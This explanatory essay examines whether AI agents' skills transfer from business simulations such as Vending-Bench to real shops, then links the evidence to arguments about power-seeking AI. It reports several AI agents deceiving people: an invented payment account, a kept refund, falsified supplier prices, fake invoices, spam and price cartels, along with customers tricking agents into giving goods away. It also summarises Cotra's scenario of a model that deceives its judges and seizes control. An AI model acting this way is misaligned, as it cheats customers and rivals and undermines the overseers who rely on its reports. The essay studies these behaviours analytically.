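Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can run a simple business for a long time without losing track. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson described the first version in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

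Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which works as follows:

1. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco that costs $2 a day.
2. It searches the internet for wholesalers, then negotiates and places orders by email.
3. Goods arrive at a storage space, and the model uses software tools to move them into the machine. It also has tools for notes and reminders.
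4. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.
5. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year. A run ends early if the model can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages, from September:

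| Model | Developer | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best model's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring how people played, so it shows that the models could have earned much more, but not that a real shopkeeper would have done so.

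### The first shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. They also acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, so the supply chain was partly staged.

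Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it made mistakes that a human manager would probably have avoided:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius merely promised to keep the request in mind.
- It told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.
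- After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss.
- It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

Customers also talked the model into giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic suspects that training it to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

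On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The model that wrote to the FBI in simulation had failed in much the same way, so this kind of failure could have been anticipated from the simulation, but the discounts could not.

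### New models, tools and procedures

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the machines had brought in more than $14,000, and staff helped order and restock for a fee.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of Anthropic's experiment at its own offices. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and the business expanded to vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

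Several changes could explain this. The newer models were generally more capable. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices went up and waits got longer, but Claudius's promises became more realistic. Anthropic considers this checking requirement one of the most effective changes.

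These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each. The customers' behavior also changed, as Anthropic's employees gradually got tired of asking for discounts.

Anthropic tried to make Claudius more disciplined by giving it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, but a manager running on the same model helped little. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

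The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered the employee who reported it a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, employees persuaded it that a colleague called Mihir had been elected to the job. Humans had to step in and also approve every purchase, so the second phase did not test whether the agents could run a business on their own.

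### The Wall Street Journal machine and Andon Market

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. One agent ran a vending kiosk in the newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000, and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the purchases included a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. The newsroom was a harsh test, since reporters looking for a story have more reason to trick a shopkeeper than ordinary customers do. But ordinary shops also face fraud, and a trick that works once can spread quickly among customers.

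In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with a Claude-based agent called Luna as its manager. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the task of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and chose whom to hire, although the workers are formally employees of Andon Labs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

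The founders were right. By September, $60,000 was left, according to a report from the news site SFGate in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that sales were far below the cost of running the AI. Rent may matter as much. It is $7,500 a month according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), so five months' rent would be $37,500, nearly the whole decline if it comes out of Luna's budget. A human manager would also have found it hard to earn that much from candles, board games and a book about mushrooms, though a good one might have chosen different stock.

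Luna's authority over people was limited too. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. One clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but said it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist.

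Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, had more basic trouble. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

The newest trial removed the human helpers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three current models each started five online businesses of their own design. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and the means to build a website and advertise. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists the rules, which banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money:

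| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The official ranking is by profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. A program that did nothing would have beaten it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had itself concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. Three days is also very little time for a new company to find customers, and no human founders took part for comparison. The result is good evidence that these models can't make money quickly with a new company, but only weak evidence of how they would do over a year.

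In an earlier trial with fewer rules, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, which the company cancelled immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

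### Which failures the simulator missed

The real trials used different models, tools and time spans from the simulated ones, so we can't match scores with profits. We can still compare the failures:

| Problem | In the simulator | In the real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track over a long run | Forgotten orders, the email to the FBI | The blue blazer, Luna's forgotten policy |
| Dishonest suppliers | Added in version 2 | Not tested in the first shop, where Andon Labs was the wholesaler |
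| Customers who talk the price down | Largely missing | Discounts, free tungsten, the newsroom giveaway |
| Finding any customers | Built in | An empty shop, ten online businesses without a single sale |
| Physical surroundings | Reduced to moving stock | Eggs without a stove |
| Law and authority | Hardly present | Onion contracts, the wrong chief executive |

The simulator's biggest omission was customers who set out to manipulate the shopkeeper. It used a formula to calculate demand from factors such as price and weather, so no simulated customer could, for example, claim to be the chief executive.

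Andon Labs used what it learned from its real machines to build version 2 of its simulator. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand costly refunds. These changes make the simulator more realistic, but most of the new opponents are suppliers, even though customers emptied the real machines.

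The simulated and real agents also tended to err in opposite directions. Claudius, the real agent, was too generous. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those amounts. The simulated models are newer than Claudius and were instructed that only the final balance counts, so either difference could explain the change. They may also bluff more freely if they recognise the simulation as a game.

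### Agents trading real goods for their owners

Shop trials rarely compare two models under the same conditions, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) made such a comparison in a market for second-hand goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English without consulting the employees they represented.

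Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and participants didn't know which until they had completed a survey. It was an all-Opus market, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

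Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, where the median price was $12, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

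Owners hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time if each person chose by tossing a coin.

This is decent evidence that general improvements in a model carry over to bargaining over real possessions, without training on the particular market. But the comparison between models comes from the mixed markets, where no goods changed hands. The agents also bargained only with other Claude agents, and not with people trying to trick them, which is what ruined the newsroom machine.

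### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

Pricing against competitors is a second test of whether strategy in simulation predicts real behaviour. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 for a bottled drink, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus.

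An invented example shows why such agreements are fragile. Suppose 300 customers a day buy from the cheapest of three machines and divide evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine sells 100 bottles and earns $65. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and earns $192, a gain of $127. If the others respond and all three prices fall to $1.60, each machine earns only $10 a day, $55 less than under the agreement. By the third day at that price, the first machine's losses exceed its gain, so undercutting is profitable only if rivals are slow to react or the game is about to end.

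Models differ greatly in how readily they collude. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one Vending-Bench run, the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate prices.

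The Arena also omits most of the risks of running a cartel. Its simulated management acknowledged every complaint but never intervened, whereas real competition authorities can impose heavy fines.

### Algorithms that keep prices high without talking

Pricing programs can learn to avoid competition without exchanging messages. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two programs sold similar products in a simulated market, and each kept a table much like the tic-tac-toe program's. For every pair of prices in the last round, the table held an estimate of the long-run profit from each price the program could charge next. The researchers measured the outcome with

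Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit after learning, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ is the profit if both sellers acted as a single monopolist. If competition would earn each seller 20, monopoly 30 and the programs earn 28, then Δ is 0.8.

In most of the experiments, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which was necessary for the vending machines' agreement.

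The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would last 57 years, so a company would probably have to train such a program in a simulator first. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), by Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues, tested programs that had learned to collude against rivals they hadn't trained with. Collusion consistently broke down and prices became competitive. The programs had overfitted to their training partners, much like the Hanabi agents with their private codes. Collusion survived, however, when the researchers restricted the strategies available to the programs.

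### Prices at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). Pricing software became widely available in Germany around 2017. The researchers had detailed price records but no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

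Stations that seemed to have adopted the software increased their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only when both adopted it. That increase was about 28% and began roughly a year later.

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The delay also fits with the software needing time to learn.

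The data can't show that the software learned to collude, because the researchers couldn't inspect it. Stations also chose whether to adopt it, a problem the study partly addresses by using adoption decisions across each brand. But the study still relies on guesses about which stations adopted the software and when. The year's delay might reflect managers learning to use it.

Fast reactions alone could have a similar effect. In the vending example, cheating was profitable because the lower price lasted a whole day. If a rival's software matches every cut within minutes, a cut wins almost no customers, so even a fixed rule written by a programmer would discourage cuts. Even if the programs did learn to keep prices high, they may have learned from live prices at real pumps, which would be adaptation rather than transfer from a simulator.

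## Whether human strategic skill carries from one setting to another

The idea that a simulated world could prepare an AI system for real institutions is appealing largely because of an analogy with humans. Ngo argues that evolution shaped people for a very different life, yet some of them run companies well. This doesn't establish whether a person who masters one strategic game will be any better at the next, which researchers have tested by giving experienced players unfamiliar games.

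### Near transfer, far transfer and shared elements

Someone who can drive one car can drive most others. Psychologists call this near transfer, because the two tasks are closely related. Far transfer is the use of a skill in a setting that looks little like the one where the person learned it, as when Latin lessons are supposed to improve a pupil's mathematics.

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) explains that, on this theory, near transfer should be common and far transfer much rarer. Strong chess players, for instance, rely heavily on recognising tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces at a glance, and none of these arrangements occurs in a pay negotiation. Negotiators and chess players both need to consider how the other side will reply,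 but that habit is probably a small part of what makes a chess master strong.

### Footballers and poker players in a card game

A penalty kick is much like matching pennies, with the goalkeeper trying to match the kicker's side, so both players need to be unpredictable. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that real penalties fit the game's equilibrium closely. Players were equally successful whichever side they chose, and their choices didn't depend on their earlier ones.

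Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, then tested whether this skill survives in a laboratory. Professional footballers and college students played a two-choice game modelled on penalties, and a four-card game that none of them had met before. In the card game, the first player wins if both show a diamond, or if both show other suits that don't match. Otherwise the second player wins. Suppose the second player shows a diamond with probability d and each other suit with probability (1 − d)/3. The first player's chances of winning are then

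d with a diamond, and 2(1 − d)/3 with any other suit

These are equal when d = 0.4. At any other value, the first player can gain by favouring one kind of card. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the first player, so both should show the diamond 40% of the time and each of the other suits 20% of the time.

The professionals' actual frequencies were 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%, while the students' were far from equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the footballers had carried their skill from the pitch to the laboratory.

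In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) found little sign that strategic skill carries from one setting to another. They recruited 46 students, 130 poker players at the World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American soccer clubs, nearly all of them professional players. The poker players played an average of 25 hours a week, and 11 of them had won a major title. In a two-card game where the equilibrium is to play red two-thirds of the time, students played red 61% of the time and poker players only 56%. In a four-card game, the soccer players' overall frequencies were further from equilibrium than those of the students or the poker players.

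Players might depart from equilibrium on purpose, to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Levitt and colleagues tested this by having 34 of the poker players face a computer. Against 21 of them, the computer exploited any departure from equilibrium, and they still departed from it. Against the other 13, the computer chose every card equally often, which is a mistake in both games. A player who took full advantage would have won 75% of the points in the two-card game and 62.5% in the four-card game. These players won 50.9% and 57.5%, so they were not very good at exploiting mistakes either.

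FORRT's *Experientia Docet*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the American study as a failed replication. That label is a little too simple, because the two experiments with footballers differed in several ways:

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Footballers | Spanish professionals | American professionals |
| Rounds | 200 in one role | 75 in each of two roles |
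| Place | University laboratory | Club locker rooms |
| Opponents | From other teams | Teammates |
| Footballers more than 10 points off equilibrium in the four-card game | About 5% | 63% in one role, 25% in the other |

The American players may also have had less skill to transfer. When asked about their penalty strategy, 44% said they always did the same thing, such as kicking left, and Levitt and colleagues note that few professionals ever take a penalty in a match. This explanation doesn't fit the poker players, whose game constantly requires bluffing. But even experts may be more predictable in their own field than the penalty data suggest. Kovash and Levitt (2009) report in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* that professionals in baseball and American football depart from equilibrium in their own sports.

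The Spanish footballers got the proportions right in the penalty game, but the case that they brought true unpredictability with them from the pitch is weak. If players chose truly at random for 200 rounds, more than a tenth of them would miss the target proportions by more than 5 percentage points. None of the footballers missed by that much. In *Does Experience Teach?*, Wooders (2010) reanalysed the data and found that players who used an option too often early on tended to use it too little later. They seem to have been correcting towards a target, which makes a player somewhat predictable.

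### Experts do better when the game looks familiar

Twelve American footballers were asked whether the card game reminded them of anything, and none mentioned penalties. They may have had a relevant skill without recognising that it applied.

In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) gave poker players a game that looked like poker. The deck has one ace and three kings, and each player gets one card. The first player bets or folds, and the second can then call the bet or fold. Calling costs 2 chips and returns 8 if the caller has the ace, 4 if both players have kings, and nothing if the first player has the ace. A caller with a king therefore gains 2 chips against a bluff and loses 2 against the ace. In equilibrium, the first player always bets with the ace and bets half the time with a king, so a caller with a king is equally likely to gain or lose 2 chips.

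The researchers compared 34 students who had played online poker, for more than two years on average, with 42 who had no poker experience. The experienced players began closer to equilibrium. The novices improved as they played, and in the second half, after about a hundred hands, the two groups bet and called at statistically indistinguishable rates.

The poker players brought habits with them as well as skill. Those who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory, whether or not it suited the new game. A company that hires a successful negotiator from another industry may likewise get both the skill and the habits.

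Familiar wording also seems to help people in business. Van Essen and Wooders describe a 1999 experiment in which Chinese managers and students played a game based on a problem in planned economies, where a firm that reveals how much it can produce gets a harder target next time. Describing the game in these terms rather than abstractly helped the managers play strategically but made little difference to the students. By contrast, construction executives who bid for contracts for a living had no advantage in an auction described abstractly.

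### Carrying a lesson from one market to another

Cooper and Kagel (2007), in *The Role of Context and Team Play in Cross-Game Learning*, studied how people carry a strategic idea between two related games. One player is a monopolist with either high or low costs, and the other is a firm deciding whether to enter the market. Entry is profitable only against a high-cost monopolist. The second firm can't see the monopolist's costs, but it can see the monopolist's output, which works as a signal.

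In the first game, the other firm expects 250 points from staying out and 187 from entering if both types of monopolist are equally likely. A high-cost monopolist can therefore keep it out by copying the output of a low-cost one. In the second game, the other firm expects 350 points from entering, so this bluff no longer works. The low-cost monopolist instead has to produce so much that copying it wouldn't be worthwhile for a high-cost one. The right moves are different, but in both games the monopolist has to think about what the other firm will infer.

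Students learned the first game and then switched to the second. When the instructions used abstract labels such as "A player", only 7% of low-cost monopolists' choices were strategic just after the switch, a lower share than among newcomers who had not played the first game. When the instructions referred to firms, costs and output, 35% were strategic, almost three times the newcomers' rate. Part of that early advantage may be due to how the other firms behaved, but realistic labels still helped in later rounds.

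Realistic labels can also hinder transfer. In another experiment, Cooper and Kagel changed the monopolist's choice from output to price and rescaled the payoffs, but left the strategic problem the same. With realistic labels, strategic play had been rising but stalled at about 39% for one block of games before rising again. With abstract labels that stayed the same, rescaling the payoffs caused no such pause. Cooper and Kagel doubt that experience in this game would help much in a signalling game about something else, such as education and hiring.

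Working in pairs helped far more than labels did. When two students made each decision together by exchanging messages, 94% of low-cost monopolists' choices were strategic before the change from output to price, and 99% afterwards. A pair has an obvious advantage, since only one member needs to see the answer. If a person working alone sees it with probability p, at least one of two people will see it with probability

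P = 1 − (1 − p)²

If two players each have a 40% chance of solving the game independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Pairs matched this benchmark at first and then beat it, so talking must have helped in some further way. In earlier work, Cooper and Kagel had linked successful transfer to seeing the game from the other firm's side, and explaining a plan to a partner may encourage players to do that.

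### What chess lessons do for other skills

These experiments tested transfer between games with similar logic. Studies of chess lessons in schools test whether skill transfers much further, to mathematics and reading. Sala and Gobet pooled these studies and found that chess pupils finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead of other pupils, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

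Most of these studies compared chess with ordinary lessons. Pupils may work harder simply because they are doing something new and expect it to help. An active control group, which gets another new activity instead, allows for this. Sala and Gobet found much smaller effects in studies that had one:

| Training | Compared with no special activity | Compared with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
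| Working memory exercises | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Chess | 0.34 (all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |

Working memory exercises did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls, which is near transfer.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later used a uniform method and put the far-transfer effect of chess at 0.13, based on nine samples. The estimate fell to 0.01 when they used only the three samples with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Three samples are few, but the estimates for music, video games and memory training were also close to zero.

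Researchers disagree about how much active controls matter. *Eye-Tracking Training Improves Inhibitory Control in Children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* cites a meta-analysis of studies with both active and passive control groups, which found almost no difference between the two types of group. If that is right, excitement and expectations may not explain why effects shrink in studies with active controls. Those studies may be better designed in other ways, which would still be a reason to trust their smaller estimates.

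Positive results continue to appear. *Benefits of Playing at School* reports that 8- to 10-year-olds who played board games during mathematics lessons improved in memory and arithmetic. But the comparison group had ordinary classes, and in some of the games the children practised mathematics directly.

Any benefit from chess may be easier to find in tasks that share mental steps with the game than in mathematics or reading. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 strong chess players with 25 psychology students on such tasks. The players solved 97.6% of puzzles that required planning a sequence of moves to rearrange balls on pegs, and the students solved 72.0%. On questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, the players got 69.4% right and the students 25.2%. The differences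 are large, but the study can't show that chess caused them, because people who plan well and distrust easy answers are probably more likely to become masters.

### Wargames and business simulations

Wargames and business simulations have much more in common with real decisions than chess does, so under the theory of shared elements they are more likely to improve those decisions. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so many times that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. But his account comes from the winning side and includes no comparison with officers who hadn't played. Success in a business simulation is also weak evidence of transfer, because the students who win may have been the most capable to begin with.

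A convincing study would randomly assign managers to a simulation or to an equally long course of case discussions, then compare their real decisions a year later. The discussion group matters because the chess studies show that training can easily look effective when it is measured against an ordinary comparison group.

### The ability to learn, and what people inherit

Chess masters and professional musicians score above average on tests of general ability, which also predict success at school and at work. Chess and music lessons don't reliably raise these scores, so the most likely explanation for the high scores is that able people take up such activities and do well at them.

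People also bring language and culture to a new job. A new chief executive can ask colleagues how the company works, read its accounts and rely on centuries of experience with contracts. The theory of shared elements explains why this knowledge transfers so well, since nearly every human institution uses words, numbers and promises, whereas a chess opening is useful only in chess.

General ability can help little without the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived on fish and a local fern that they knew how to prepare. John King, the expedition's only survivor there, lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

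Ngo's analogy depends on this general ability to learn, along with language and culture, and not on skill at any particular game, so the failures of footballers and chess pupils don't refute it. Training a neural network from random parameters is more like evolution, which produced the human mind, than like chess lessons, which slightly change a mind that already works. But the experiments do undermine a simpler argument, that AI systems will transfer strategic skill from games to other settings because people do.

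The analogy also doesn't show whether a game world could produce such a learner. Humans acquired language and culture by living among other people, and most of the simulated worlds described earlier have no language or culture.

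## What the evidence means for the argument about power-seeking AI

A person who moves from chess to business already understands other people and has their own aims, but an AI system trained on games may lack both. This matters for the argument that AI systems could come to seek power over people. That argument starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with a very wide range of goals, so a capable system with almost any ambitious goal would have a reason to acquire them.

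Game training would make power-seeking AI more likely only if the skill the agent learned in the game worked in the real world, the agent had an accurate model of human power, and the goals it pursued in the real world were harmful to people. An accurate model of human power is the core of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

### Three claims that can come apart

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Some of the examples below are invented:

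| Skill transfers | Accurate model of human power | Harmful goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A racing drone that beats champions |
| No | Yes | No | A language model that can explain why shops fail but sells metal cubes at a loss |
| No | No | Yes | A game agent that hoards whatever it can reach but can't open a real door |
| Yes | Yes | No | A brilliant adviser whose goal is to stay under human control |
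| Yes | No | Yes | A pricing program that keeps petrol expensive and has no concept of a customer |
| No | Yes | Yes | A would-be fraudster whom every bank sees through |

The adviser is based on a remark in *AGI safety from first principles*, where Ngo points out that even a highly agentic system might never seek influence if its goal is to remain subordinate to people. He also describes a system that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. Such a system could gain power without aiming to and do a lot of damage. But it couldn't plan to keep that power, so it poses a different problem from the one Carlsmith describes.

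Although the claims are logically separate, they may not be statistically independent. The chance that all three are true is

P(skill) × P(model, given skill) × P(harmful goal, given skill and model)

Suppose each claim has a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. If the same kind of training tends to produce either all three or none, that chance could be as high as 50%. Most of the experiments with games, robots and shops provide evidence only about the first claim, so we can't use them to estimate the chance that all three are true.

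### Learning about people from games or from text

An agent trained only in a game can learn about people only what the game contains. However long AlphaZero played chess, it could not have learned that people have bank accounts. Text contains far more about how people gain and lose power, and developers can train an agent on both text and games.

Ajeya Cotra imagined such a combination in 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. A company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, as follows:

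1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data.
2. It learns to imitate what a person would do at a computer. It sees the screen and produces keystrokes.
3. It practises a wide range of tasks by reinforcement learning, including mathematics, programming, business advice, and games such as chess, StarCraft, Go and poker. Human judges supply much of the reward, though in a game they may simply use the score.
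4. Magma puts a huge number of copies to work on scientific research and continues to train them on the results.

Games are only a small part of the third step, and Alex starts learning about people in the first. Cotra contrasts OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which arguably memorised large numbers of specific moves and tactics, with language models, which respond fairly sensibly to unfamiliar instructions. Her explanation, which resembles the Procgen result, is that a model that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately can't memorise them all, so training pushes it towards general principles, including some about how people think.

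Alex also acquires what Cotra calls situational awareness. It can reason about being a machine learning model, about how Magma trains it, and about the psychology of the people who judge its work. It then discovers that deceiving the judges sometimes earns more reward than honesty, and it learns to look safe. Once copies of Alex are working faster than anyone can follow, taking control is the best way to secure future reward or achieve most other goals.

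Cotra considers this outcome more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to automate science, and developers take only basic precautions. She made the second assumption because she found it plausible, and the other two to simplify the discussion. Her argument is therefore about what would probably happen if all three held, and it doesn't show that they do.

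There is now better evidence for one part of the argument, that a general-purpose language model can influence real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first two studies, talking to an AI system moved people's opinions by an average of 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. World championship debaters did worse, even after practising with a coaching tool, and so did professional canvassers. In a separate test, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

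The advantage came mainly from speed and volume, as the researchers showed by slowing the AI down:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |

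The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test where the systems' skill came from, but language models learn most of what they know about people from text. If that is where the skill came from, training on text has already produced systems that influence people more than agents trained mainly on games have. Cicero succeeded about half as often as people when it tried to persuade human Diplomacy players, though it used a much older and smaller language model.

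Changing a stranger's opinion is only a small part of strategic competence. The people in these studies had nothing to bargain over and no coalition to break up, and the researchers note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. AI systems may learn how human power works from text, but practice against opponents may be more useful for long plans that other people are trying to block.

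### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization can leave even an agent with both skill and knowledge skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe's group had used to study overfitting.

The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

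Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. Then

R = R′ on every training level, but R ≠ R′ once the coin moves

The training score therefore can't depend on whether the agent pursues the coin or the right-hand end, and the right-hand end seems to be the easier goal to learn. Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

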